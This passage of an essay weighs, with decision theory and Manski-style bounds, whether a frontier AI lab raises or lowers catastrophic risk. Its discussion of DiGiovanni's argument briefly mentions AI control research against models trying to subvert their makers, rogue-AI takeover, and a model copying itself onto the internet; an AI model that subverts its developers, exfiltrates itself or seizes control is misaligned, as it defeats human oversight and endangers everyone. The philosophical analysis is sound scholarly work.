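*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. One reason to doubt the distinction is that a case may look simple only because nobody has thought about it hard enough. For example, people who stop to help old ladies might arrive home later and calmer, which might affect their families in some systematic way. But a slight imbalance like that wouldn't make the case complex in Greaves's sense, which requires substantial reasons on both sides.

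### Meetings, founders and recruits

Suppose a lab is choosing between Tuesday and Wednesday for a routine meeting. The choice will change who talks to whom in the corridor, and could conceivably affect whether someone notices a fatal flaw in a model ten years later. But for any story in which meeting on Tuesday leads to that discovery, there is a matching story in which meeting on Wednesday does. The long-run effects cancel in expectation, so the lab can pick whichever day suits more people. If the meeting is instead to decide whether to release a dangerous model on Wednesday morning, this is no longer a case of simple cluelessness, because the lab has an obvious reason to meet on Tuesday, before the planned release.

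Founding a competing lab is a case of complex cluelessness. A new competitor puts pressure on its rivals, but it also gives them an example of safer practices to copy. It is more plausible that the lab's existence would make rivals rush than that its absence would make them rush just as much.

Channel C in the example ledger, the effect on rivals' conduct, has a midpoint of zero, which is easy to misread. The expected far effect of moving a meeting is also zero, but because of a symmetry that channel C lacks. Someone estimated how strongly rivals would copy the lab's precautions and how strongly they would cut corners, and the estimates happened to balance. Another assessor could reasonably arrive at a different midpoint.

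Track records could help in some complex cases. Joanna Burch-Brown argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we can favor them without tracing every effect. This works well for acts like keeping promises, which people have done many times. It is much less useful for founding frontier labs, because there have been only a few and they influenced one another.

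Hiring a researcher away from a rival is harder to classify. If you knew nothing that distinguished the two labs, her move would be close to a simple case, since she could do as much good or harm at either. The case becomes more complex as you learn more about the labs. Suppose she works on safety, and her research would lower risk by 0.005 percentage points at the new lab and by 0.003 at the old one. The move then lowers risk by 0.002 points. But if she had persuaded her old employer to delay risky releases, and her departure adds 0.003 points, the move raises risk by 0.001 points overall. Her departure might instead alarm the rival into hiring two more safety researchers. Unlike the effects of a routine meeting, some of this can be investigated, for example by asking her what she was able to change at her old job.

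### Considerations that reverse the verdict

*Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) compares the predicament to hiking with a broken compass. You have been carefully working out your direction and how much water to carry, and then you notice that the compass's magnet has come loose, so the needle could be pointing anywhere and your careful work no longer helps. A crucial consideration is an idea or fact that would overturn your conclusion about what to do, rather than slightly correct it.

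In the example ledger, such a discovery might be that rivals would have built equally capable systems on the same schedule without the lab. Channel A would then fall from +0.6 to zero, and if the other two estimates stayed the same, the total would fall from +0.1 to −0.5.

A crucial consideration can also reverse the conclusion drawn from the previous one, and the next can reverse it again. Bostrom calls this a deliberation ladder and illustrates it with nanotechnology. Nanotechnology could bring better medicine and clean energy, so we should fund it. But terrorists could use it to make weapons of mass destruction, so we shouldn't. Yet someone will develop it eventually, and it is better if responsible people do, so we should fund it. If responsible people are already ahead, however, more money only leaves less time to prepare. But perhaps nobody will prepare seriously until a large project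 is under way, and a project that starts earlier will take longer, so we should start at once. On the other hand, it might be safer to develop superintelligent AI first, since it could protect us from nanotechnology, and that is a reason to oppose the funding. Finally, open opposition would make enemies of the scientists we need to influence, so it might be better to work with them.

Anthropic's founding premise closely resembles the third step, and the complaint that the company speeds up AI resembles the fourth. Someone who stops at either step will have a firm opinion about Anthropic, but the argument has no obvious last step.

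Bostrom recommends changing one's estimates less than a striking new argument seems to warrant, because another may follow. He also recommends avoiding hasty actions that can't be undone. This advice counts somewhat against founding a lab, because closing it later doesn't remove the competitors it attracted. It also counts against letting someone else's lab go ahead unopposed, if that can't be undone either.

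He thinks some directions are clearer than others. His best guesses in 2014 were that faster work on controlling AI was good and faster computer hardware was bad. He also thought that the first team to build advanced AI should ideally be years ahead of the next, so that it could slow down at the end. He was much less sure about economic growth. He thought that even a secretary who sets up a mailing list for a computer science department might make the world worse in expectation, because a more efficient department could bring AI sooner. Creating the mailing list is as mundane as scheduling a meeting, but it systematically affects the speed of research.

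Greaves points out that choosing a degree, having children and giving up caffeine can also involve complex cluelessness, and most people make such decisions without being paralyzed. So it may be a mistake to be paralyzed by larger ones. But Bostrom's talk suggests that everyday decisions differ because billions of people have tried to live good lives and learned from the results. The founder of a frontier lab has almost no comparable experience to draw on. That is a good reason to trust ordinary judgment less in this case, though it doesn't show what should replace it.

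### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, would join OpenAI's board and, with another member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the money. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be far more influential than organizations working only on reducing risk.

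Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI's initial emphasis on distributing AI widely might reduce risk or might increase it, for instance by making misuse easier. But its published reasoning contains no estimate of how much the money might speed up AI. Open Philanthropy did disclose that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

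The prediction about OpenAI's influence was right. OpenAI created a for-profit company in 2019, received $1 billion from Microsoft and released ChatGPT in 2022. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 after Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, co-founded Anthropic. In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with the support of Helen Toner, a board member who had worked at Open Philanthropy. Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board.

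Knowing all this hasn't settled whether the grant raised or lowered risk. One participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, saw effectively no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. More probably, OpenAI would have run short of money earlier and created the for-profit company sooner, or its other funders would have given more. In the first case, the grant may have delayed OpenAI's commercial expansion, the opposite of what critics of the grant usually fear.

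Another participant thought the money could have mattered more, and compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. With no other money, $30 million gives a 26% chance of success. The same $30 million would add about 9.5 percentage points if OpenAI already had $100 million, but only about 0.001 points if it had $1 billion. The original funders had pledged up to $1 billion, which suggests a small effect, but only if OpenAI could have used those pledges. A former board member of another AI lab objected to the comparison because that lab's investors had been willing to pay for a good story and modest progress.

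The effect of the board seat is even harder to establish. The participant who had reviewed the messages said that Karnofsky pressed OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to show what any board member changed. The attempt to remove Altman in 2023 could be evidence either that the board was a real check on the company or that trying to use that check destroyed it. Karnofsky later described the grant as neither among Open Philanthropy's better ones nor among its worse ones.

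The grant may also have made OpenAI seem more respectable to people worried about AI risk. If so, some of them may have gone to work there and done useful safety research, and others may have helped build stronger models. Some eventually left for Anthropic, so a full assessment of the grant would depend partly on whether Anthropic raises or lowers risk.

OpenAI's budgets and board minutes from those years could show which experiments the company would have cut without the money and which decisions Karnofsky changed, but not everything that would have happened if Open Philanthropy had declined to make the grant. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that questions about what would have happened often have no true answer, because "if you had gone to the pub" doesn't specify when you would have arrived, and a difference of a millisecond could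 change who is born. Open Philanthropy could also have declined in many ways, such as by offering half the money or funding a rival. It still makes sense to ask how probable a catastrophe would have been in each case, but the grant could have lowered risk compared with one kind of refusal and raised it compared with another.

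## Imprecise probabilities, unawareness and the case for suspending judgment

Open Philanthropy could not have known how its grant to OpenAI would change the probability of catastrophe. It could have acted on a best guess, but complex cluelessness makes such a guess hard to defend, because a nearby number seems just as good, even when it leads to the opposite decision. Some philosophers therefore think we should hold a set of probabilities, called imprecise credences, and suspend judgment when those probabilities lead to opposite decisions.

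### The ledger with a range of probabilities

In the example ledger, hold channel A (speeding up AI) at its midpoint of +0.6 and channel B (safety research that others use) at −0.5. Reduce channel C, the effect on rivals' conduct, to two possibilities. Either rivals copy the lab's precautions, which removes 1 percentage point of risk, or they cut corners to keep up, which adds 1 point. If p is the probability that they copy:

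expected net effect = 0.6 − 0.5 − p + (1 − p) = 1.1 − 2p

At p = 0.5 this gives +0.1, the same total as before. Suppose the assessor has studied how AI companies respond to one another and can rule out values of p below 0.3 and above 0.7, but has no reason to favor any value in between. The expected net effect ranges from −0.3 points (at p = 0.7) to +0.5 points (at p = 0.3). The lab lowers risk at some of these values and raises it at others, so the assessor can't say which it does.

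The assessor has no view about which values of p between 0.3 and 0.7 are more likely, so they have no basis for averaging over the range. Treating every value as equally likely would give an average of 0.5, and the lab would raise expected risk by 0.1 points, but "equally likely" is itself a view. *Should you go with your best guess?*, by Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, also distinguishes indeterminate belief from a credence with low resilience, which new evidence could easily change. A person's credence that an untested coin will land heads has low resilience, but it is still exactly 1/2 and they can bet on it, whereas someone whose belief is indeterminate has no exact credence.

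Suspending judgment also differs from thinking that two options are equally good. Suppose the lab adopts a new precaution that removes 0.05 points of risk regardless of what rivals do. The range for its net effect becomes −0.35 to +0.45, so it is still unclear whether the lab raises or lowers risk. Philosophers call this insensitivity to mild sweetening. If having the lab and not having it had been exactly equally good, any improvement would have made having the lab better. With this range, only an improvement of more than 0.5 points would bring every estimate below zero.

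The assessor can still say that the precaution makes the lab better, because it lowers risk for every value of p. So someone can be clueless about whether a lab should exist and have firm opinions about how it should behave.

### What maximality permits

With a single probability, the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected value. A set of probabilities can give each option many expected values, so choosing between options requires a different rule. Under one such rule, maximality, an option is permissible unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set.

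Founders who care only about catastrophic risk might have to choose between starting the lab with the new precaution, starting it without the precaution, and not starting it. Under maximality, they may not start it without the precaution, but either of the other choices is permissible. A founder who starts the lab with the precaution and a colleague who refuses to join therefore both act permissibly, and concern for safety requires neither choice.

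*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) applies the rule to charity. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children at an average cost of about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation, the bednet charity that Greaves discussed, saves a young child's life for about $4,500, by the estimate Mogensen cites. Judged by these direct effects alone, the Against Malaria Foundation seems the clear choice for someone who wants to do the most good. But bednets could also indirectly change the chance of human extinction. Nobody knows in which direction, and even a minute change would outweigh all the other effects. Mogensen cites Bostrom's calculation that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.

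Mogensen argues that if the donor's set of probabilities properly reflects this ignorance, it will include some on which Make-A-Wish does more good than the bednets. Under maximality, a donor who cares only about the impartial good therefore need not prefer either option.

Mogensen acknowledges that nobody can prove the set must be so wide. One obstacle is that a precise credence can be appropriate even when the objective chance is unknown. If you draw a coin from an urn in which every biased coin has a counterpart with the opposite bias, your credence in heads should be exactly 1/2, even though you don't know how your coin is biased. The case for a range of credences depends on the evidence being ambiguous rather than merely missing. Mogensen appeals to the intuition that our evidence about the far future is ambiguous, and thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who disagrees.

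Mogensen claims only that we can't dismiss maximality as a decision rule, since the alternatives also have serious faults. One alternative judges each option by its worst expected value, which would require everyone to be extremely pessimistic. But maximality is awkward too, because with three or more options it can permit one that isn't the best under any probability function in the set.

### The argument from unawareness

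Mogensen's donor can at least name the effects that cause the problem. *Brief notes on key limitations* objects that this understates the problem because it leaves out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. DiGiovanni made such considerations central to a 2025 series of essays. He uses "unawareness" for both consequences we have never conceived of and those we conceive of only coarsely, such as "misaligned AI takes over", which covers a huge variety of futures with very different values.

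DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument* (2026) restates the case in three premises:

1. To justify preferring one action to another on impartial grounds, it isn't enough that the action seems good by some rule of thumb. We must in some sense expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no basis for expecting this idealized self to favor either action, or to find them equal. We should not invent a precise expected value or force ourselves to make a best guess.
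3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified, on impartial grounds, in preferring any action to any other.

The first premise requires only that the reasons favor one side overall, so pointing to one good effect of an action isn't enough. The premise doesn't require anyone to know what the idealized self would conclude. A person with exactly matching reasons on both sides could expect a value of zero.

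The argument depends mostly on the third premise. DiGiovanni thinks we can trust our intuition to allow for what we've overlooked if we understand the relevant mechanisms deeply and have a record of success in similar cases. Both conditions hold for a good mechanic diagnosing a car, but neither holds for anyone judging an action by its effects on the whole future, which may involve superintelligent AI, space colonization and contact with other civilizations. Our record with such judgments consists largely of reversals like those in Bostrom's deliberation ladder.

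DiGiovanni works through an example about AI control, which is research on how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their makers. He describes the figures as wild guesses. Suppose the research lowers the probability of a lasting takeover by rogue AI by 2 percentage points and raises the probability of a lasting future run by benevolent humans by 1 point. Nearly all of the remaining point goes to futures worth nothing. If the takeover is worth 0.7 on some scale and the benevolent human future is worth 2.0, the research makes the world better by 0.0058 units. If the human future is worth only 0.2, perhaps because people turn out to be less thoughtful than the AI would have been, the research makes the world worse by 0.0122 units.

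In both versions the research lowers the probability of a takeover by the same 2 points. The answer changes only because of doubt about how bad a takeover would be compared with the alternative. DiGiovanni's argument covers all consequences, everywhere and for all time, whereas a lab's net effect on risk concerns only the probability of catastrophe. Someone could accept his entire argument and still believe that Anthropic lowers catastrophic risk, while denying that this makes the company good for the universe overall.

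The narrower question is easier, but the same doubts apply to it. DiGiovanni's range for the effect of control research on the probability of takeover is −2 to +1 percentage points. The research might increase the probability by speeding up AI development, making companies complacent or drawing people away from more useful work. Similar side effects make a lab's net effect hard to estimate.

### The case for a single best guess

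The second premise conflicts with a long tradition that says rational people have precise credences, even if they can't state them. Adam Elga has a well-known argument for this view, which Mogensen sets out using two bets. You know that someone will offer you both, one right after the other. Bet A pays $15 if some claim is false and loses you $10 if it is true. Bet B pays $15 if the claim is true and loses you $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain.

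Suppose your credence in the claim runs from 0.3 to 0.7. Each bet alone is then worth between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so maximality permits you to refuse the first and then the second. You can therefore pass up a guaranteed $5 without making an impermissible choice at either step. If you had one precise credence and cared only about expected winnings, you would never refuse both, because bet A is worth taking if the claim's probability is below 0.6 and bet B is worth taking if it is above 0.4.

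A defender of imprecise credences can apply maximality to whole plans instead of single choices. Refusing both bets is worse than taking both on every probability, so no permissible plan includes two refusals. The drawback is that if you have already refused bet A, you must take bet B, even though the earlier offer did not make bet B any more attractive. DiGiovanni accepts a drawback of this kind in his answer to related arguments. Those arguments rely on the premise that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, not on opportunities you have already passed up. He finds this much less plausible than his first premise.

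It would be odd to give up such a natural assumption lightly, but Elga's argument is less useful to an assessor than it looks. It gives a reason to settle on some value of p, but not on any particular one. In the example ledger, p = 0.5 means the lab raises risk by 0.1 points, and p = 0.6 means it lowers risk by 0.1 points. An assessor who picks 0.6 to be consistent will have a verdict, but no better grounds for it than before.

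Others defend precise guesses on practical grounds. Nate Soares points out that we have to choose eventually, and that delaying is also a choice. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't give us a reason to think one option better. Gregory Lewis and Carl Shulman argue that people who use precise credences make better decisions. DiGiovanni objects that this is circular, because we can't say which method does better on average without deciding how much weight to give each kind of decision, which amounts to assuming a precise probability distribution.

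His objection is less convincing where results come back quickly. People can see that one election forecasting method is more accurate than another without settling any philosophical dispute about averages. But nobody will ever score an estimate of what would have happened without Anthropic, so the practical argument is weakest on this question.

Another defense of best guesses treats unawareness as a limit on thinking rather than a lack of facts. West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, suggests that when a new argument changes our minds, we often already had the relevant facts but hadn't combined them. On this view, our estimates are like intermediate results of an unfinished calculation. This describes many considerations about AI labs quite well, since anyone in 2015 could have worked out that a careful lab might provoke its rivals. But an intermediate result is a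 good guide only if the remaining steps are unlikely to change the answer much, and DiGiovanni claims that here they often reverse it.

### Whether intuition does better than chance

Lewis has a more modest argument against the second premise. Good forecasters beat chance on hard geopolitical questions, and judging which actions tend to do good uses similar mental skills. Our judgments of which actions do good should therefore be at least slightly better than chance, which is enough to prefer one action to another.

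Suppose that following your intuition removes 1 point of risk if the intuition is right and adds 1 point if it is wrong. If it is right with probability q:

expected change in risk = 1 − 2q

When the stakes on each side are equal, a tiny advantage over chance is enough to settle the direction of the expected change, as with the near-even odds for AI safety projects. But if you can only say that q lies between 0.47 and 0.55, the expected change ranges from +0.06 to −0.10, so its direction is undetermined.

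DiGiovanni doubts that we can exclude values below 0.5. He thinks success at near-term forecasting is only weak evidence that our intuitions are accurate on questions this different, and he finds it unclear how to weigh that evidence against the biases that determine which ideas occur to us. Michael Dickens, who entered the 2026 competition, objected that next year's politics are also unprecedented in many ways, yet we trust the best forecasters about them. DiGiovanni replied in September that the difference is one of degree.

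The disagreement about Anthropic somewhat supports his caution. If half of a group of well-informed people intuitively think the company raises risk and the other half think it lowers risk, intuition in that group is no more accurate than a coin flip. Some members may still have much better judgment than others, but an outsider would need some way to recognize which ones do.

### Where cluelessness begins

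A common objection to the third premise is that the consequences we haven't thought of should cancel out, as they do in simple cluelessness. MacAskill and Soares have defended versions of this objection. DiGiovanni replies that these consequences lack the necessary symmetry, because every new discovery changes the balance between good and bad effects.

For example, suppose an assessor learns that rivals can train their models on the outputs of a lab's models, and adds this harmful channel to the list. The discovery may be evidence that there are more harmful channels to find. Or perhaps the lab's critics have searched harder for harms than anyone has searched for benefits, in which case the undiscovered channels could be mostly good. Robi Rahman, a reader of the 2026 summary, thought this refuted the whole argument, because if we can learn from discoveries which way our estimates are biased,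 we should correct for the bias and carry on. DiGiovanni answered that the discoveries are evidence of biases in several directions, so it's unclear what the correction should be. Rahman's advice would work if the assessor had good evidence about how people came up with the channels on the list, but hardly anyone records this.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different problem, which is that we never have a complete model of a decision, even when choosing a job or running a company. If that doesn't make us clueless in ordinary life, it isn't obvious why it should when the stakes are cosmic. DiGiovanni answers that we become clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. In the ledger, an assessor with a range of 0.6 to 0.7 for p isn't clueless, because the lab lowers risk throughout that range, but an assessor with a range of 0.3 to 0.7 is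 clueless, because the lab lowers risk in only part of it.

The test is clear once someone has fixed the range, but the range has vague edges. If the lowest value an assessor admits is 0.55, the case is borderline, and small differences in judgment about which values are reasonable will decide whether the test gives a verdict. Some of the arbitrariness Ngo complained about has therefore moved from where the line is drawn to how the range is chosen.

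Jim Buhler, whose entry was shortlisted in the competition (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), explored where cluelessness might begin by imagining a series of choices. The first is whether to press a button that is certain to cause human extinction. Later ones include stopping a hostile superintelligence, stopping a president who wants to wipe out humanity, and trying to persuade the US government to take nuclear risks more seriously. Each step adds ways for a well-meant action to backfire. For instance, preventing a nuclear war could backfire if surviving it might have made civilization more careful to avoid the next one. One of Buhler's characters thinks cluelessness begins well before the first realistic choice but can't say exactly where.

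The boundary can be vague and still exist, like the one between day and night. But DiGiovanni needs it to come before every choice that anyone actually faces, which is much harder to establish than its existence. An engineer's choice to stop a dangerous model from copying itself onto the internet would be near the start of Buhler's series, while founding a competing lab is far along it because so much depends on how other people respond. It would be reasonable to accept the third premise for founding the lab and reject it for the engineer's choice.

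### The 2026 competition

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* devoted to DiGiovanni's argument. Its essay competition drew 76 entries. In addition to the ordinary prizes, PhilEvents' *CFP* lists a further prize of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution.

The winner, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions* (Thornley 2026), disputes the first premise and then the step to the conclusion. Suppose you are so clueless about some claim that its probability could be anything from below 1% to above 99%. You can save 100 people if the claim is true, save 100 people if it is false, or save one person for certain. Neither gamble is better than the sure thing at every probability in that range, so by DiGiovanni's standard you can't justify preferring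 either gamble to the sure thing. Yet at every probability at least one of the gambles is better, and choosing the sure thing seems plainly wrong.

If a fair coin decides which gamble you take, you save 50 people in expectation on every probability, so flipping the coin beats saving one person even by DiGiovanni's standard. If real choices ever have this structure, we can sometimes justify preferring one action to another.

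The same thing can happen in the example ledger. Suppose the founders could instead campaign for stricter rules, which does the most good if rivals would otherwise cut corners. The campaign's expected effect on risk is 2p − 1.3 points, which ranges from −0.7 at p = 0.3 to +0.1 at p = 0.7. Neither the lab nor the campaign is better than doing nothing at every value of p. But a founder who flips a coin to choose between them lowers expected risk by 0.1 points whatever p is, because the two effects change with p by equal amounts in opposite directions.

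Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, admired the argument but was reluctant to accept that anyone must prefer the coin flip. After the coin lands, the founders have to carry out a project that, by their own beliefs, is no better than doing nothing. They would have to stick to their plan because of how they arrived at it, much like someone who must take Elga's second bet because they refused the first. The hedge also works only if the founders know that the two projects depend on p in opposite ways, and they can't know this if both projects might backfire for reasons nobody has thought of.

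Thornley concluded from the argument that we should avoid actions that are not the best on any probability in our set, and choose one that is uniquely the best on at least one. To rule actions out, Thornley proposed comparing each one with close variants. For example, we could hardly learn by reflection that giving $5 to a charity is better than giving either $4.99 or $5.01. A reader pointed out that $5 might still be as good as the other two amounts, and Thornley conceded that the test fails.

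Clifton's main objection was that being best on one probability is very weak support for an option. Continuing to work for a relatively responsible AI lab might be best on one probability and terrible on another, on which leaving to campaign for a pause would be better. In the ledger, for example, founding the lab is better at p = 0.7 and not founding it is better at p = 0.3, so Thornley's rule permits both, as maximality does.

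Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second prize, criticizes maximality itself. In the example ledger, suppose p runs from 0.549 to 0.95. The lab's expected effect on risk then runs from −0.8 to +0.002 points, and because that range includes a slight increase in risk, maximality does not favor the lab. If a trivial piece of evidence raises the bottom of the range for p to 0.551, the lab becomes the better option at every probability in the range. Vinding finds it implausible that such weak evidence could change the verdict when all the earlier evidence in the lab's favor did not.

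*A note against the maximality rule*, another entry, makes a similar complaint, with an AI pause as the example. Someone who thinks the probability that a pause lowers risk is between 0.45 and 0.65 evidently leans towards supporting it. But if the possible benefit and harm are the same size, maximality permits them to support the pause, oppose it or do nothing, just as it would if they had no information.

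Vinding would replace the all-or-nothing verdict with one that comes in degrees. One of the formulas he considers divides the difference between two options' midpoints by half the combined width of their ranges. For the lab with p between 0.3 and 0.7, this gives 0.1 / 0.4, a degree of 0.25 in favor of not founding it. The precaution worth 0.05 points reduces that to 0.125, so this measure, unlike maximality, responds to small improvements.

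Unfortunately, the formula's result also depends on where the assessor draws the edges of the range. If p could be as high as 0.9 instead of 0.7, the lab's midpoint would move from +0.1 to −0.1, and the formula would favor founding it. DiGiovanni and Clifton both doubted that anyone can locate the edges well enough to know even the direction of such a score. Clifton also noted that adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking. Vinding replied that these faults are mild compared with those of maximality, and that other graded measures might avoid them. He has a good case that strength of support should count for something, but that doesn't settle the choice for an assessor who is unsure whether to include 0.9 in the range.

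The other second-place essay defended a form of bracketing, which means basing decisions only on the consequences one isn't clueless about. The judges did not award the large prize, and Aldred and Tremlett report that the entries had not significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since DiGiovanni and Mogensen were two of the three judges, but it does suggest that nobody found a simple mistake in it.

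Crisford (2026) begins *A case for ignoring unawareness* with the reply that if the argument from unawareness is right, no action is better than any other, so we lose nothing by assuming it is wrong. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, which can guide us even if impartial reasons can't. For example, someone who is clueless about a lab's effect on the whole future might still refuse to help it mislead a regulator. If they ignored the argument, they might use an unsupported estimate of the long-run benefits to talk themselves into helping.

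DiGiovanni thinks that people who reject the second premise, and insist on a best guess about all consequences, have to include the strange considerations as well as the familiar ones. For an AI lab, that means considering research, competition and regulation, but also how much better a future run by humans would be than one run by AI, and what other civilizations might do with the space if neither humans nor AI survived.

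## Bounds on the net effect and how to decide when they include zero

Someone who refuses to settle on a best guess for the net effect can still put bounds on it, which are the lowest and highest values compatible with the evidence and their stated assumptions. Since 1989 the economist Charles Manski has developed a method for finding such bounds, called partial identification. A researcher works out what the evidence alone implies, then adds assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows the range.

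### What evidence can establish by itself

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) distinguishes between having too little data and having the wrong kind. US election polls, for example, now commonly get answers from fewer than 2% of the people they approach (Dominitz and Manski 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*). A poll ten times larger with the same response rate would more precisely measure the views of people who answer polls, but would reveal nothing more about everyone else. Economists call this an identification problem. Any question about what would have happened under a different policy has the same problem, because nobody can observe both outcomes. Only a different kind of data, or an assumption about the missing outcomes, can help.

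Manski and Pepper (2011), in *Deterrence and the Death Penalty*, applied the method to American homicide rates. The Supreme Court let states resume executions in 1976, and by 1977 states with 70% of the population had death penalty laws. Those states had 9.7 homicides per 100,000 people, and the others had 6.9. The difference suggests the laws add 2.8 homicides per 100,000. But the rate in the states that adopted the laws had been 10.3 in 1975, so a comparison over time suggests the laws prevent 0.6. The rate in the other states fell further, from 8.0 to 6.9, and allowing for that suggests the laws add 0.5.

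Each of these estimates depends on an assumption about homicide rates that nobody observed. Manski and Pepper began by assuming only that the missing rates were between 0 and 35, since no state's rate in either year was above 32.8:

rate if every state had the law = 0.7 × 9.7 + 0.3 × (0 to 35) = 6.8 to 17.3

rate if no state had the law = 0.3 × 6.9 + 0.7 × (0 to 35) = 2.1 to 26.6

Manski's worst-case bounds put the effect between 6.8 − 26.6 = −19.8 and 17.3 − 2.1 = +15.2. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, shows that bounds of this kind on the difference between two policies always include zero. The data can rule out very large effects, but they can't show whether the effect is positive or negative without further assumptions.

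If the death penalty would have had the same effect in 1975, when no state could use it, the range narrows to between −9.6 and +15.2. If the national homicide rate would also have stayed the same between 1975 and 1977 without the new laws, the range is −2.8 to +7.7. Some other assumptions about that trend determine whether the death penalty increases or deters homicides. It must increase them if the rate would otherwise have fallen by at least 3 per 100,000, and deter them if the rate would have risen by at least 8.

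Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." Strong assumptions give precise answers, but fewer people have reason to believe them. Manski uses the term "dueling certitudes" for cases where two camps make different strong assumptions and each announces a confident answer. The term fairly describes much of the argument about Anthropic.

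Not everyone finds such wide ranges useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, says that the statistician William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys in the 1950s but abandoned them because they were often too conservative. It adds that the bounds are often uninteresting in practice because they often include zero. That is a reasonable complaint from someone who needs an answer. But when both sides of a dispute cite the same record as proof, bounds that include zero are useful because they show that the record supports neither side without extra assumptions.

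### One history

Manski and Pepper had data on fifty states and the District of Columbia, but there is only one history of AI. The closest parallel is their data for 1975, when no state had the death penalty. Those data showed the homicide rate without the death penalty, but not what it would have been with it. Anthropic's case is the reverse, because we can observe only the world with the company in it. Even for that world, the probability of a bad outcome is only a credence.

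Suppose an assessor is sure that the probability of catastrophe with the lab is 10%. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains that, for an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the worst-case method sets the unknown probabilities to 0 and 1. The probability without the lab could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the net effect could range from −90 to +10 percentage points.

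Researchers who study many separate groups can often narrow their estimates by combining the ranges from each group. Manski imagines three clinicians whose data put their patients' probability of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1. If the true probability is the same for all three, it must be between 0.5 and 0.6. Someone assessing an AI lab's net effect can't narrow the range this way, because there is only one world to observe.

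Climate scientists also can't observe the past century with different emissions. Several dozen groups run climate models, and there is no agreed way to identify the best one. Manski and two coauthors therefore recommended forecasting with every credible model and choosing a policy knowing that any of them might be correct. An assessor could treat models of the AI race the same way, keeping the different answers instead of averaging them. But a range taken from race models deserves less trust, because they rest on simplifying assumptions about how companies behave, whereas climate models share the same basic physics.

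### Bounds on the example ledger

The example ledger has a much narrower range than −90 to +10, but only because it starts from stronger assumptions. It assumes that its three channels cover everything and that each effect is somewhere in its stated range:

lowest net effect = 0.2 − 0.8 − 1.0 = −1.6 points

highest net effect = 1.0 − 0.2 + 1.0 = +1.8 points

If we assume that the lab does not worsen rivals' conduct, channel C is at most 0 and the range becomes −1.6 to +0.8, which still includes increases in risk. If we also assume that the safety research in channel B at least offsets the speed-up in channel A, the range becomes −1.6 to 0, and the lab can't raise risk. The second assumption isn't enough by itself either, because rivals might still respond badly, and the net effect could then be as high as +1.0.

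A critic can use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion. If the lab doesn't improve rivals' conduct, the range is −0.6 to +1.8. If the speed-up also adds at least as much risk as the safety research removes, the range is 0 to +1.8, so the lab can't lower risk.

Amodei would presumably accept the assumption that Anthropic does not worsen rivals' conduct, which is a modest version of his "race to the top". CA23, a critic, has conceded this about some competitors' safety practices. But channel C is the total effect on rivals' conduct, and a rival might copy Anthropic's safety tests and still release its models sooner because of the competition. Zarkesh, who thinks Anthropic intensified the race, would reject the assumption.

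It is less clear what the signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement* would say. They include Geoffrey Irving, the advocate of a temporary pause. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing, and its introduction says the company's rivals are racing too, but it does not claim that Anthropic caused them to race. Someone could sign it and still believe that the rivals would have behaved as badly or worse if Anthropic had never existed.

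People who agree about rivals may still disagree about whether safety research offsets the speed-up. Christiano thought his work on RLHF had barely sped up AI, so he could accept that the work's safety benefits offset the speed-up it caused. The commenter who blamed RLHF for a much larger speed-up probably could not.

Suppose every value in each range is equally likely and the channels are independent. The assumption that C is at most 0 then has a 50% chance of being true, and the assumption that B offsets A has a 37.5% chance. The chance that both are true is only about 19%, but the chance that the lab does not raise risk is 45%. The two assumptions together are sufficient for a favorable verdict but not necessary, so refuting one of them does not show that the lab raises risk.

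*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* recommends reporting how much each assumption narrows the range. In the ledger, the range is initially 3.4 points wide. The assumption about rivals removes 1.0 point, and the assumption about safety research removes another 0.8. If Anthropic and its critics published their reasoning this way, readers could see which assumptions the two sides disagree about and what evidence would help. A rival's internal records of why it brought forward a release would bear directly on channel C, while another survey of expert opinion would mostly add more of the kind of data we already have.

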